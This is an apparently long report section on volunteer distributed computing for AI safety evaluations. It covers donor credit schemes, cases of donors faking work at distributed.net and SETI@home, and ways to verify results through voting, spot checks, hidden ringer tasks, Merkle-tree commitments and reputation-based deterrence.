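If every job involves the same calculation, the project can time it once on a known computer and grant a fixed amount of credit. For less predictable jobs, the server multiplies the running time by the hardware's peak speed. This overestimates the work, because programs never reach peak speed, and graphics cards usually fall further short than ordinary processors. For a job that needs 10 units of arithmetic, the server would estimate 20 units on a processor running at half its peak speed and 100 on a graphics card running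 at a tenth of its peak. The server compares the averages for the two versions of the program and scales the graphics card's figure down to 20. It makes a similar correction for each computer, so one that always reports too high a speed should gain little extra credit once the server has some history for it. If several donors ran the same work unit, they all receive the same credit, which is an average that gives less weight to extreme values.

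Fixed credit per task is simpler but encourages donors to pick the easy jobs. Driver's mathematics project, NumberFields@home, sets the credit for each batch from average running times (Driver, 2023, *Reduced credit per work unit*). One donor got 194 credits per task whether it took 40 minutes or almost 5 hours. In September 2025, Driver reported that some people in a credit competition were aborting tasks that started slowly and keeping the quick ones.

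Aborting slow prompts could distort an evaluation, because a long chain of reasoning takes much more time to generate than a short refusal. The coordinator would send the aborted prompts out again, but any analysis done before their answers came back would include too many short answers. Paying per token would remove the temptation to abort, but a donor could then earn more by changing the settings so that the model gives needlessly long answers. A reasonable compromise is to pay per token up to a limit set in advance, and only for answers that pass the project's checks.

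In theory, a project could instead use Shapley values, which credit each donor with the average improvement they bring across every possible order of joining. An exact calculation for 20 donors would require valuing more than a million groups. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, point out that the method also needs a verifiable measure of usefulness, often from a public test set. Evaluations rarely have such a measure. If all accepted answers are equally useful, a donor's Shapley value is the number of accepted answers they supplied, which the coordinator can count directly.

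### Folding@home's bonus for speed

Folding@home deliberately pays more for quick results, because many of its researchers use one round of results to set up the next. Folding@home's *Points, stats & passkey* gives the formula:

points = base points × max(1, √(k × deadline / time taken)).

The base points depend on how long the work unit takes on a reference machine, and *k* is normally 0.75. For example, a work unit that takes the reference machine six hours might be worth 1,000 base points. Under the standard rules, donors have 7 days to earn a bonus and 10 days to earn any points.

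| | Slow machine | Fast machine |
|---|---|---|
| Days per work unit | 5 | 0.5 |
| Points per work unit | 1,225 | 3,873 |
| Points per day without the bonus | 200 | 2,000 |
| Points per day with the bonus | 245 | 7,746 |

The fast machine does 10 times as much work and earns about 32 times as many points. Donors qualify for the bonus only if they have returned at least 10 eligible work units and at least 80 percent of all those assigned to them. The 80 percent requirement discourages donors from dropping slow work units.

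Donors argued about the bonus after Folding@home introduced it in 2010. In the forum thread *Bigadv points change*, Vijay Pande, then the project's director, compared the bonus to paying extra for next-day delivery. One donor calculated that a machine finishing a large work unit in a day earned 117,570 points a day, while one finishing it in 12 hours earned 332,537, and asked whether those 12 hours were worth over 200,000 points. Much of the increase comes from doing twice as much work, since the faster machine gets only 41 percent more points for each work unit. But donors couldn't judge whether even 41 percent was fair, because they didn't know how much a faster result helped the research.

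The bonus also changed how some donors set up their computers. By default, the client downloads the next work unit when the current one is 99 percent done, so the machine never sits idle. A participant in another forum thread, *Question*, reports that several donors turn this off to gain a few points. The clock starts when the server assigns a work unit, so requesting it later raises the bonus, though the research loses a little computing time.

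Most evaluations don't need a speed bonus, because their prompts are independent. Speed matters more at the end of a batch, when a few late results can hold up the analysis. Anderson suggests giving these last jobs to fast, reliable computers and perhaps sending out extra copies, which avoids rewarding speed the rest of the time.

### Donors who cheated

Some donors have gone beyond adjusting a setting and reported work they never did. In 1999, a Russian team reached first place at distributed.net, a project that searched for encryption keys by trying every possibility. According to *CPU Contests No Trivial Pursuits* (1999), the team had altered its software to fetch keys and immediately report them as tested. If the server had sent the team the correct key, the team would have reported that it didn't work, and the search would have failed.

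SETI@home had similar trouble. In April 2000, it removed a team that had suddenly entered the top 20, apparently by cheating (Knight, 2000, *Eccentrica Gallumbits Gone, Team Mac Observer Returns to #20*). The New York Times reported in 2001 that donors seemed to have tampered with fewer than 1 percent of work units. Even so, Anderson, the project's director, estimated that in some months it had spent half its resources on catching cheats.

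Investigations are a particular burden for small projects. In January 2020, the administrator of a chemistry project at the University of Angers suspended an account on suspicion of credit cheating and complained about the time this took from research (damotbe, 2020, *Credits and Gridcoin*). An update after "fruitful exchanges" suggests the case may have been less clear than it first looked.

An administrator of PrimeGrid, which searches for prime numbers, wrote in *Demonetization of BOINC credit for PrimeGrid Project* that people had cheated there too, even when credit was worthless. The administrator feared that more people would cheat if they could turn credit into money, and that a faked result could hide a prime and add years to the search. Nobody knows how common cheating is, because these are only the cases that projects noticed.

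### A few donors do most of the work

A tenth of the donors at climateprediction.net earned about 60 percent of the credit. The average donor in that group had done more than 13 times as much as the average donor outside it, and the top 0.2 percent had each done more than 50 times the overall average. Some of the biggest contributors don't use home computers. The first machine on PrimeGrid's *top hosts* list, for example, has two Nvidia L40S graphics cards, which are made for data centres.

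Suppose a safety project invites 50 donors and their contributions follow climateprediction.net's pattern. The top five would do 60 percent of the work, or about 12 percent each. If one of them left, every study would take about 14 percent longer, which is inconvenient but manageable.

Bad results from one of them would be more serious. In the earlier example of an evaluation with 50,000 answers, 6,000 would come from this donor. Suppose the model refuses 80 percent of the prompts, but the donor has loaded the wrong version, which refuses only 50 percent. Without checks, the project would report a refusal rate of 76.4 percent. If the study compared eight wordings and this donor ran every prompt for one wording, that wording would seem to reduce refusals by 30 percentage points.

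The coordinator should therefore randomly divide each part of a study among many donors and check more results from the largest donors. BOINC avoids sending two copies of a work unit to the same volunteer, so a donor with ten computers can't confirm their own answers unless they use several accounts.

### Matching the work to the machine

The same job might take five minutes on one donor's computer and a week on another's. BOINC lets a project create jobs of several sizes and sends the larger ones to faster machines. It can also keep a large file on a donor's computer and, when possible, send that computer jobs that use it. A donor would then not have to download a 25-gigabyte language model again for every job. But if each donor kept only one model, differences between models could not be separated from differences between donors, so some donors should run at least two.

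Balancing is harder when the machines are training one model together, as in DeDLOC, a system Diskin and colleagues built in 2021. Each participant's computer works through training examples at its own pace and calculates a gradient, a list of suggested changes to the model's parameters. Once the group has processed a set number of examples, the computers average their gradients and update the model. A slow computer contributes fewer examples, so the fast ones don't have to wait for it to finish an equal share.

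The averaging can still hold everyone up if some connections are slow. If the group processes *S* examples per second and needs *B* for each update, and the slowest participant receives averaged values for *A* parameters per second out of *P* in the model, then

updates per second = min(S/B, A/P).

DeDLOC assigns roles to make training as fast as possible. A computer with a good graphics card and a poor connection mostly calculates gradients, while one with a fast connection and no graphics card can spend all its bandwidth on averaging them. The system recalculates the roles about twice a minute as people join and leave.

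In a test with 16 rented machines, slower connections made training about 2.5 times slower. Assigning roles then sped it up by about 47 percent, and adding four helpers without graphics cards raised the gain to over 60 percent. With eight more machines that worked part-time, the group reached 74 percent of the speed of the original 16 on fast connections.

Diskin and colleagues then asked 40 volunteers, 30 of them Bengali speakers, to train a Bengali language model called sahajBERT. The volunteers used 91 devices, usually with 15 to 35 active at once. The median device contributed about a day and a half of computing, but some volunteers ran several devices and gave more than 200 hours. Training took 8 days and was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100 data-centre graphics cards.

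On a test of sorting news articles, sahajBERT scored 92.0 percent, while XLM-R, a much larger model trained on 500 data-centre processors, scored 90.1. It scored slightly lower than XLM-R on recognizing names, 95.5 against 96.5. So a small group with very unequal computers can train a useful model for a language that had few such models.

It was an easier test than a fully public project, though. The researchers added 16 cloud graphics cards, some volunteers used free cloud services instead of home computers, and only approved participants could join. The model had just 17 million parameters, which kept data transfers small, but each device still used about 7 gigabytes of traffic per hour.

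Since DeDLOC, joint training has reached much larger models, but mostly on professional hardware. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on data-centre graphics cards that contributors supplied from several countries. Safety researchers who only want to evaluate a finished model can avoid the balancing problem by giving each computer another batch of prompts whenever it finishes one.

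### Who decides which experiment runs?

When several researchers share a project's donated computers, BOINC gives each of them a balance of computing time. The balance grows at a steady rate up to a maximum and falls as the researcher uses the computers. BOINC runs jobs from the researcher with the highest balance first.

Suppose a pool supplies 200 machine-hours a day and two researchers each earn 100 a day, up to a maximum of 1,000. Ana runs jobs constantly and has a balance of zero. Ben has been away and has saved 1,000. If Ben submits a job of 600 machine-hours, it runs first and finishes in three days. If he submits one of 5,000, he has priority for five days, until both balances reach 500, and then they share the machines equally. This gives occasional users quick service, but the maximum stops them from saving enough to take over the pool for months.

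Anderson's team used the same method to divide computing among whole projects. Donors had tended to stay with projects they knew, partly because switching meant starting again with no credit. BOINC had already begun adding up each donor's credit across projects, but new projects still struggled to attract people. In 2019, Anderson described Science United, a service that lets donors choose fields of science and assigns their computers to suitable projects. It vets the projects first and can promise a new one a certain amount of computing before anyone spends money setting it up.

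People decide which projects to admit and how fast each balance should grow, and the formula applies those decisions. Donors have some say because BOINC lets them mark subjects they prefer or refuse. No similar body seems to exist for AI safety experiments, but a small panel of researchers could approve proposals and set the rates. The panel may favour questions its own members work on, so reserving a little computing time for newcomers' pilot studies would help. Members should also step aside when a proposal concerns a model made by their employer.

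### Are leaderboards a good idea?

Korpela and colleagues say SETI@home's leaderboards led some donors to run it on more computers, and even to buy machines with several graphics cards. Team rankings led others to recruit friends and family. Folding@home's *Rules & Policies* describes the project as a kind of contest for some donors and sets rules for fair play. This evidence comes from the organisers' own observations, and nobody has compared similar projects with and without leaderboards.

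But rankings also give people a reason to cheat, and they can make donors resent accounting mistakes. When Rosetta@home cut one donor's credit in 2006, the donor groundhog warned that many of his teammates were thinking of leaving unless they got a good explanation. Another donor in that thread gave Rosetta less computing time because it awarded less credit than other projects for the same work. At NumberFields@home in January 2026, Driver accidentally reduced the credit per task by 11 percent when the tasks had become about 36 percent longer. Donors complained while he was on holiday. He corrected the rate after he returned but didn't restore the credit they had already lost.

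A public project that needs thousands of computers will probably gain more from a leaderboard than it loses, provided it grants credit only after checking results. A project with 50 invited donors has less to gain, and a single administrator may not have time to handle disputes over credit. A small project could instead show donors which studies used their results. AuspexAI, a newer project, refuses to use scores or badges.

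## How do repetition and spot checks catch false results?

A coordinator can't watch a donor's computer at work, so it has to judge the answers that come back. It can give the same work unit to several donors and compare their answers, or it can check a random sample. Repeating every work unit uses a lot of donated computing. Checking a sample uses much less but misses rare false answers.

### Running each work unit more than once

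Einstein@Home, which searches telescope data for pulsars, treats every volunteer's computer as unreliable and possibly malicious. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes how the project's coordinator therefore accepts a result only if different volunteers' computers agree on it after running the same task.

Suppose that each returned answer is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that false answers to the same work unit always match. This is the worst case for voting. With three copies, a false answer wins if exactly two are false or if all three are:

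chance of accepting a false answer = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If 5 percent of answers are false, about 0.7 percent of the accepted ones will be. If 20 percent are false, about 10 percent get through. For a majority of *m* out of 2*m* − 1 copies, the chance is

the sum, for j from m to 2m − 1, of C(2m − 1, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(2m − 1 − j),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

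| False answers before voting | Accepted with 2 of 3 | Accepted with 3 of 5 | Accepted with 6 of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.12% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |

Voting therefore works well when false answers are rare and poorly when they are common. If 5 percent of the 50,000 answers in the earlier example evaluation are false, two-out-of-three voting reduces the number of false answers from 2,500 to about 360.

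Hardware faults seldom produce the same wrong answer twice, so voting usually catches them. Wrong answers are more likely to match by chance when the answers are short. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two donors who each pick a wrong option at random will agree a third of the time. If each donor is wrong 5 percent of the time, two-out-of-three voting would then accept a false answer on about 0.25 percent of questions.

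Anderson describes running two copies of each work unit, and a third only if the first two disagree. The error rate is the same as with three copies every time, because a third answer can't outvote two that match. If 5 percent of answers are false, the first two disagree at most 9.5 percent of the time, so each unit needs about 2.1 copies on average. The example evaluation would take about 73 machine-nights, compared with 35 unchecked and 104 with three copies of every unit.

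In *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (2006), Kondo, Araujo and colleagues recommend that when a task takes days, its copies be compared while they are still running. Each machine regularly sends a hash, a short fingerprint, of its saved progress. If the hashes differ, at least one copy has gone wrong, and the coordinator can act before either finishes. They calculated that for a task with 1,000 such checkpoints, and a 0.1 percent chance of an error before each, this could reveal an error 30 to 45 percent sooner. A project that trains small networks for a week at a time could use this method, provided correct runs give identical hashes.

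### Sending copies to similar machines

SETI@home allowed small differences between answers, but that doesn't work for every calculation. In many physical simulations, a tiny rounding difference grows until two correct runs give very different results. BOINC handles this with homogeneous redundancy, which sorts computers into groups whose members should give identical answers and sends all copies of a work unit to one group. A coarse grouping uses the operating system and the processor's maker, and a finer one also uses the processor model. BOINC can also require every copy to use the same version of the program, because the versions for ordinary processors and graphics cards may give valid answers that can't be compared.

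Sending copies of a work unit to similar machines makes honest answers easier to compare, but it also makes every copy more likely to share the same bug. The coordinator can catch such bugs by rerunning a few work units on a different kind of machine. Small groups of similar machines also mean longer waits for a suitable computer, and they could help a saboteur, who might register several accounts and report the same rare hardware for all of them. For language models, similar hardware helps only partly, because even honest runs on one machine can differ.

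### Checking reliable machines less often

BOINC uses a method called adaptive replication to repeat less work. The server counts how many of a machine's answers in a row have matched those from other machines. It keeps a separate count for each version of the program, because a computer may be reliable on its processor but not on its graphics card. Once the count passes a threshold, the server sends only some of that machine's tasks to other machines for checking, and this share shrinks as the count grows.

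Replication originally used half of SETI@home's computing power. Korpela and colleagues report that trusting proven machines cut this to a few percent. Some of a trusted machine's work, chosen at random, was still sent to another machine as well. If the two answers didn't match, or the trusted machine's answer contained an impossible value, that machine lost its trusted status until it had returned a number of valid results.

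Suppose a server copies a machine's first 10 work units, then copies work unit number *N* with probability 10/*N*. Over 1,000 work units, it copies about 56, or 5.6 percent. But if a saboteur does the first 1,000 honestly and falsifies the next 100, the server has a 38 percent chance of copying none of those 100. An evaluation project could cut that chance to about 0.6 percent by never letting the copying rate fall below 5 percent.

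### When donors work together

The voting formula assumes that donors act independently. In *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms*, Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues (2009) considered saboteurs who contact each other and lie only when they hold most of the copies of a task. These saboteurs never lose a vote, so the honest donor looks wrong whenever there is a disagreement.

Suppose 3.5 percent of donors are saboteurs and each tries to cheat on 3.35 percent of their work units. With two-out-of-three voting, Silaghi and colleagues' formulas give about 4 false answers per million if the saboteurs act alone and about 240 if they collude.

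One person can also act as a group of colluders by opening many accounts, known as Sybil identities. If someone adds 10 accounts to a project with 50 honest donors, and every account gets an equal share of the work, that person holds at least two of the three copies for about 7 percent of work units. If they add 50 accounts instead, the share rises to half. Made-up answers need hardly any computing, so one laptop could run all 50 accounts. A project that invites people its organizers know is much harder to attack this way than one that accepts anyone with an email address.

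Silaghi and colleagues suggest running three copies of every work unit and waiting before deciding which answers to accept. The coordinator first uses the voting records to identify machines that lose votes in the pattern expected from independent errors. In the remaining disagreements, it treats donors who outvoted someone with an otherwise honest record as suspect and sends those work units out again.

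This worked in simulations in which most donors were honest and the saboteurs didn't know about the method. But if colluding donors hold all three copies, there is no disagreement to investigate. The coordinator can catch them only by checking some unanimous answers on a machine it trusts.

### Checking a random sample

A spot check can be as simple as running a donor's work again on the researcher's own computer. If a donor skips a share *x* of the work and makes up the answers, the chance of escaping *n* independent checks is

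(1 − x)ⁿ.

A donor who skips 10 percent of the tasks and makes up the answers has about a 12 percent chance of getting through 20 spot checks undetected. This assumes that the donor can't predict which tasks will be checked and that a check always detects a made-up answer.

| Share of answers faked | Chance of escaping 20 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching the donor |
|---|---|---|
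| 50% | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of faked answers and hardly at all on the total number of answers, so spot checks add little computing to large jobs. If 50 donors each supply 1,000 of the 50,000 answers in the example, checking 29 from each donor means recomputing 1,450 answers, or 2.9 percent, which would take the researcher's card about eight hours. If the job were a hundred times larger, with the same donors, the same eight hours of checking would be enough to catch anyone faking a tenth of their work.

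But a saboteur can do damage by faking far fewer than a tenth of their answers. A donor who changes 10 of their 1,000 answers escapes 29 checks about three-quarters of the time, and the finding could depend on those 10. Suppose a model complies with only 20 of 50,000 harmful requests. The researcher can easily recompute all 20 reported cases, which would expose any that a donor invented. Cases that a donor hid by reporting a refusal are much harder to find, since they are scattered among nearly 50,000 genuine refusals. For a finding that depends on such rare answers, the researcher should run every prompt again with unconnected donors or on trusted machines.

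### Hiding tasks with known answers

Jannotti, Küpçü and Lysyanskaya point out that checking an answer often takes as much work as computing it, but for some problems the coordinator can create tests with far less work. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed hiding tasks with known answers, which they called ringers, among the real ones.

Ringers suit searches like those at distributed.net, where donors try every key in a range to see whether any produces a given result. The coordinator secretly chooses a few keys in a donor's range, computes their results, and adds these results, the ringers, to the list the donor must look for. The donor can't tell which results are ringers, and can only find the matching keys by searching. The coordinator does one calculation per ringer, while the donor may have to try millions of keys. Ringers would have caught the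 Russian team that cheated at distributed.net.

If a donor skips 10 percent of the range, each ringer has a 10 percent chance of falling in the skipped part, so the spot-check formula applies. A donor who knows how many ringers there are could stop after finding the last one. On average, this saves half the work with one ringer but only about 5 percent with 20, because the last ringer is then about 95 percent of the way through the range. The coordinator can also vary the number of ringers and keep it secret.

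The researcher has to make ringers by running some prompts on a trusted machine first, because an evaluation isn't a search. The researcher can use each ringer with several donors, but donors who compare their prompts will notice which ones they share. Ringers also need to look like the rest of the test. If all the real prompts are about chemistry and the ringers are about geography, a cheat can run the geography prompts and make up answers to the rest.

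Jannotti and colleagues raise another problem, which is that some answers are easy to guess. If a model refuses 80 percent of the prompts, a donor can skip 10 percent of the work, report those answers as refusals and be right four times out of five. If a guess is right with probability *g*, the chance of escaping becomes

(1 − x(1 − g))ⁿ.

If a donor fakes 10 percent of the results (*x*) and each guess has an 80 percent chance of being right (*g*), 20 randomly chosen ringers miss the faking 67 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent if guessing never works. Using only ringers that the model is known to answer lowers the figure to 12 percent again. Requiring the full text of each refusal also helps, because a made-up refusal then has to match what the model would write.

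SETI@home also planted artificial signals, called birdies. In *SETI@home: Data Analysis and Findings*, Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025) used them to test their own later analysis, not to check whether donors had done the work.

### Committing to answers before the check

Any spot check fails if the donor learns which answers the coordinator will check and still has time to compute them. The easiest way to prevent this is to have the donor upload all the answers before the coordinator chooses which to check. For tasks that produce too much data to upload, Du and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2004 in which the donor sends one short fingerprint of all the answers and keeps the answers.

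The donor's computer hashes each answer into a fingerprint of fixed length. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. Changing any answer changes the root, and nobody can practically find a different set of answers with the same root.

The coordinator picks a random sample only after the donor has sent the root. The donor then sends each sampled answer with the neighbouring fingerprints along its path up the tree. The coordinator checks that each answer is correct and leads to the same root. A donor who skipped an answer can still compute it after being asked, but it won't match the root already sent.

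These proofs are small because each level of the tree halves the number of fingerprints, so ten billion answers need only 34 levels. At 16 bytes per fingerprint, the proofs for 1,000 checks come to about half a megabyte.

TIG Foundation's *Probabilistic Verification* describes a current network that spot-checks its participants' calculations. If half of a participant's solutions are fake, three random checks catch the fraud 87.5 percent of the time.

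The scheme fixes the answers but doesn't show that the unchecked ones are right. A donor can still guess likely answers, and the coordinator still needs a way to check the sample. The donor must also be unable to influence which answers the coordinator checks. If the choice depends only on the root, which saves a round of messages, a donor who skipped 10 percent of the work can change one made-up answer, recalculate the root, and repeat until all 20 checks miss the skipped part. That takes about eight tries on average. Lin and Zhang prevent this by combining the donor's logged result with a public random number released afterwards, so neither the donor nor the coordinator can control the choice.

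Most language-model evaluations don't need a Merkle tree. The researchers want all the answers anyway, and the text is small, so donors can upload it before the coordinator draws the sample. The tree is useful if the researchers also want a record of the model's internal calculations, which can take up far more space than the text.

### Combining votes, spot checks and a donor's record

Luis Sarmenta studied how to get low error rates without repeating everything many times. As Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, explains, the coordinator can spot-check donors, ban anyone it catches and discard all their earlier answers. If a fraction *f* of donors are saboteurs, the coordinator checks a fraction *q* of the work, and each donor does *n* work units, then even saboteurs who cheat at the best rate for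 avoiding detection can't push the average share of false accepted answers above roughly

f / ((1 − f) × q × n × e),

where *e* is about 2.718. With 20 percent saboteurs, 10 percent of the work checked and 50 work units per donor, this is about 1.8 percent. Voting would need five matching answers to do about as well, while the spot checks add only 11 percent to the work.

Cutting the error rate from 1.8 percent to one in a million by spot checks alone would require far more work from each donor. Sarmenta therefore added voting and a measure he calls credibility, the estimated probability that an answer is correct given what is known about the donors who returned it. Donors gain credibility by passing spot checks, and an answer gains credibility when more donors return it. The coordinator keeps sending out copies of the task until an answer's credibility reaches a chosen threshold.

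For example, suppose the threshold is 99 percent. A new donor's answers are thought to be right 80 percent of the time, while a donor who has passed many checks is right 99.9 percent of the time. The coordinator can accept the experienced donor's answer without a second copy. If two new donors agree, the probability that they are right, assuming false answers always match, is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94.1 percent.

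Three matching answers from new donors raise the estimated probability that the result is correct to 98.5 percent, and four raise it to 99.6 percent, so the coordinator needs four to meet its threshold. The extra copies go mainly to donors with the shortest track records.

Sarmenta tested the combined method by simulating 200 donors who worked through ten batches of 10,000 work units. When 20 percent of the donors were saboteurs and the target was one false answer in a million, the method needed about three times as much computing as running everything once, while he estimated that voting alone would need more than 32 times as much. In another version, each vote also counted as a check on the donors who took part. That version met the target with a little over 2.5 times the computing, even when the coordinator couldn't ban anyone.

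A banned donor can often rejoin under a new name. With ordinary spot checks, saboteurs who leave after 20 work units and rejoin as newcomers could raise the error rate in the example from 1.8 percent to about 10 percent.

A credibility estimate is reliable only if its assumptions hold. The coordinator must guess an upper limit for the share of saboteurs. The calculation treats matching answers as independent evidence, so two accounts owned by one person would count as two separate confirmations. The method also relies on donors continuing to behave as they have so far.

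### How often donated results are wrong

How much checking a project needs depends on how many false results it receives, which few projects have measured. Kondo and colleagues measured it in XtremLab, a BOINC project that recorded how much spare processing power home computers had. Each machine uploaded a file every ten minutes, and a program checked that the format was right and the numbers were possible. They analysed about 600 machines, each with more than a week of processor time, over three months in 2006.

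On average, 0.22 percent of results were wrong, and the worst machine got 9.8 percent wrong. About 35 percent of the machines returned at least one bad result, but a tenth of those machines caused 70 percent of the errors. If the project had banned every machine that made a mistake and discarded its earlier work, it would have lost about 40 percent of its useful output, compared with less than 5 percent if it had banned only the worst tenth.

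At the average rate, an evaluation with 50,000 answers would contain about 110 false ones. If errors were independent, two-out-of-three voting would leave fewer than one. Kondo and colleagues found no sign that machines tended to fail together.

Spot checks did less well against these errors. They quickly find a machine that is often wrong, but one that errs once in a thousand results can go undetected for years. Kondo and colleagues calculated that checking 10 percent of the work would reduce errors to one in 100,000 only after each machine had done more than 5,300 work units, but their formula gives about 17,000 units. If each unit takes a day, even 5,300 would take 14.5 years.

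Machines' reliability also changed over time. About half of those that made errors in one period had made none in the period before, so Kondo and colleagues trusted voting more than methods that rely on a machine's past record. SETI@home's experience is more encouraging. Korpela and colleagues say replication worked well, and they describe no trouble after they began exempting proven machines. They don't report how often two copies disagreed, so it is hard to compare the two projects.

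The true error rate on XtremLab was probably higher than 0.22 percent, because a wrong number that looked reasonable would have passed. The published abstract of *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* describes the errors as input or output failures, and the study could not show whether any came from cheating. It also tested ordinary processors, while language models run mostly on graphics cards. Two-thirds of the graphics cards in the Folding@home test mentioned earlier showed memory errors.

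A new project can estimate its error rate by running its first few thousand work units twice. If errors are rare and independent, two copies disagree about twice as often as a single copy is wrong. Ten disagreements in 2,000 pairs would suggest an error rate of about 0.25 percent. For language models, the project first has to know how often two honest runs disagree. It should also repeat the estimate periodically, since donors and their machines change.

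## What deters cheating when there is no pay to withhold?

Checks catch some false results, and they also discourage people from submitting them, provided that a cheat has enough to lose. A self-interested person has no reason to cheat if

p × d × L ≥ g,

where *p* is the chance that the coordinator audits a result, *d* is the detection rate (the chance that an audit recognizes a false result), *L* is what the cheat then loses, and *g* is what cheating gains them. Suppose a coordinator audits 1 percent of results and recognizes 90 percent of the false ones it audits. Someone who can save 10 cents by faking a result must then stand to lose at least $11.11. A paid service can create that loss by withholding money, but a volunteer project has to find something else that donors would mind losing.

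### A paid network that holds back earnings

Lin and Zhang propose a network in which owners of graphics cards sell language-model output to strangers. The network holds each payment for several days and confiscates all of a worker's held payments if an audit finds that the worker cheated. These unpaid earnings serve as collateral, so workers need almost no deposit to join.

A worker who earns *r* per job, does *λ* jobs a day and waits *W* days for payment has *rλW* at stake. Faking a job saves less than *r* as long as honest work is profitable, because the computing must then cost less than the payment. Setting the gain to *r*, to be cautious, gives

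p ≥ 1 / (d × λ × W).

The network therefore needs 1/(*dW*) audits per worker per day, however many jobs the worker does. A busier worker has more jobs to check but also more pay to lose, and the two effects cancel out. With a detection rate *d* of 90 percent and a wait *W* of seven days, this is 0.16 audits a day. Lin and Zhang double it for safety, to about 0.3 audits per worker per day, or one job in 630 for a worker who does 200 a day.

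New workers have no earnings to lose, so the network audits nearly all their first jobs, then gradually audits fewer. Auditing a newcomer takes 16 to 26 re-runs in total, depending on how busy they are.

Audits also hurt honest workers, because some will wrongly condemn them. Let *f* be the false-flag rate, the chance that an audit condemns an honest job, and *ε* the share of income that honest workers will tolerate losing this way. The audit rate has to be high enough to deter cheats and low enough to keep honest workers. Both limits fall in proportion as a worker's pending earnings grow, so a suitable rate exists only if

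f / d ≤ ε.

If honest workers tolerate losing 1 percent of their pay and audits detect 90 percent of cheating, the false-flag rate can be at most 0.9 percent. At that limit, an honest worker loses a week's pay about once every two years. A longer wait or a busier network doesn't raise the limit. The doubled audit rate lowers it to 0.45 percent, since honest workers face twice as many audits.

The operator of BeeNet, the market whose prices appear in the electricity calculations above, says the market holds earnings for seven days and re-runs some jobs. Lin and Zhang present BeeNet as an early example of their design, but they couldn't verify how it works internally and don't say whether they help run it. They sent it 32 requests, too few to show whether the scheme deters cheating.

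It matters that the network confiscates the whole deposit, because a penalty that takes only a fraction of it shrinks after each detection. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) study such partial penalties in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. Suppose a provider deposits $100 and saves 20 cents by faking a job, while the network audits 1 percent of jobs and takes a fifth of the remaining deposit for each fake it detects. The expected penalty for faking a job is 20 cents at first, which just offsets the saving. After the first detection, the deposit is $80 and the expected penalty is only 16 cents, so faking becomes profitable. Shang and colleagues estimate that in three existing designs a patient cheat could earn 1.5 to 8 percent more than an honest provider, although each design looks safe when judged on a single job. A volunteer project that deducts a few points per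 offence would have the same weakness.

### Taking the payment away

If donors have nothing to lose, *L* is zero and the inequality fails for any positive gain, even if the coordinator audits every result. But a donor who only wants to save electricity can switch the program off, which is easier than faking the work and saves at least as much. Faking therefore makes sense only for someone who wants the credit or status that a project gives for work, or who wants the result to be false.

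Lin and Zhang's remark that unpaid volunteers have no motive to cheat is therefore right about saving electricity but wrong about earning credit. A project can deter volunteers who cheat for credit because they also have credit to lose.

Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro (2013), in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion*, model volunteers who value recognition and pay nothing for computing. Such volunteers gain nothing by faking, so even a tiny chance of a check makes honesty the better choice, and the coordinator can send each task to just one donor. If computing does cost something, their formula for a check that always detects cheating becomes

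p > cost of computing / (value of the credit + any further penalty).

Running a 350-watt card for an hour costs about 15 cents at the Californian electricity price used earlier. If a donor values the credit for that hour at 20 cents and would lose only that credit if caught cheating, the coordinator has to check more than 75 percent of the work to deter cheating. If the donor would also lose past credit that they value at $10, checking 1.5 percent is enough. The model leaves out hardware faults and donors who want to do damage.

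### Standing as collateral

A donor's accumulated record can therefore deter cheating in place of withheld pay, but how well it works depends on how the coordinator scores it. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Computing*, compare three scoring rules. The first is roughly the share of checks a donor has passed. The second multiplies the score by a fixed fraction (here, one half) after each failure and never restores it. The third imitates BOINC by counting the checks passed since the last failure, *N*. The score is zero until *N* reaches 10 and 1 − 1/*N* from then on.

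| Rule | New donor | After passing 50 checks | After then failing one | After passing 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of checks passed | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Halve after each failure | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Count since last failure | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under the first rule, an experienced donor loses almost nothing by cheating once. The second punishes cheats permanently but gives newcomers a perfect score, so a donor who fails a check is better off opening a new account. Donors can't do this in Christoforou and colleagues' model, which has a fixed set of participants, but they easily could in a public project. Only the third rule starts newcomers with the lowest score.

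The risk of losing a good score deters donors only if they also want what the score brings. Some want a place on the leaderboard. A safety project could also thank donors with long records by name in papers, or reserve its more interesting tests for them. AuspexAI, for example, has trust tiers. A pool like AI Horde could take away the priority donors have earned, but most of them never use it, so the threat would probably deter few.

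False flags are a bigger problem here than in a paid network, because a donor may lose a record built over years rather than a week's pay. At a false-flag rate of 0.9 percent, an honest donor who faces 100 checks a year has a 60 percent chance of failing at least one. If each failure wiped out the donor's record, the project would soon drive away its most active donors. The coordinator should re-run a disputed result on a trusted machine, and ask the donor about it, before taking anything away.

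### What it costs to start again

According to *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (Biersdorfer, 2001), SETI@home could cancel a cheat's account fairly easily, but the cheat could then get another. The penalty is therefore only having to build up a new account.

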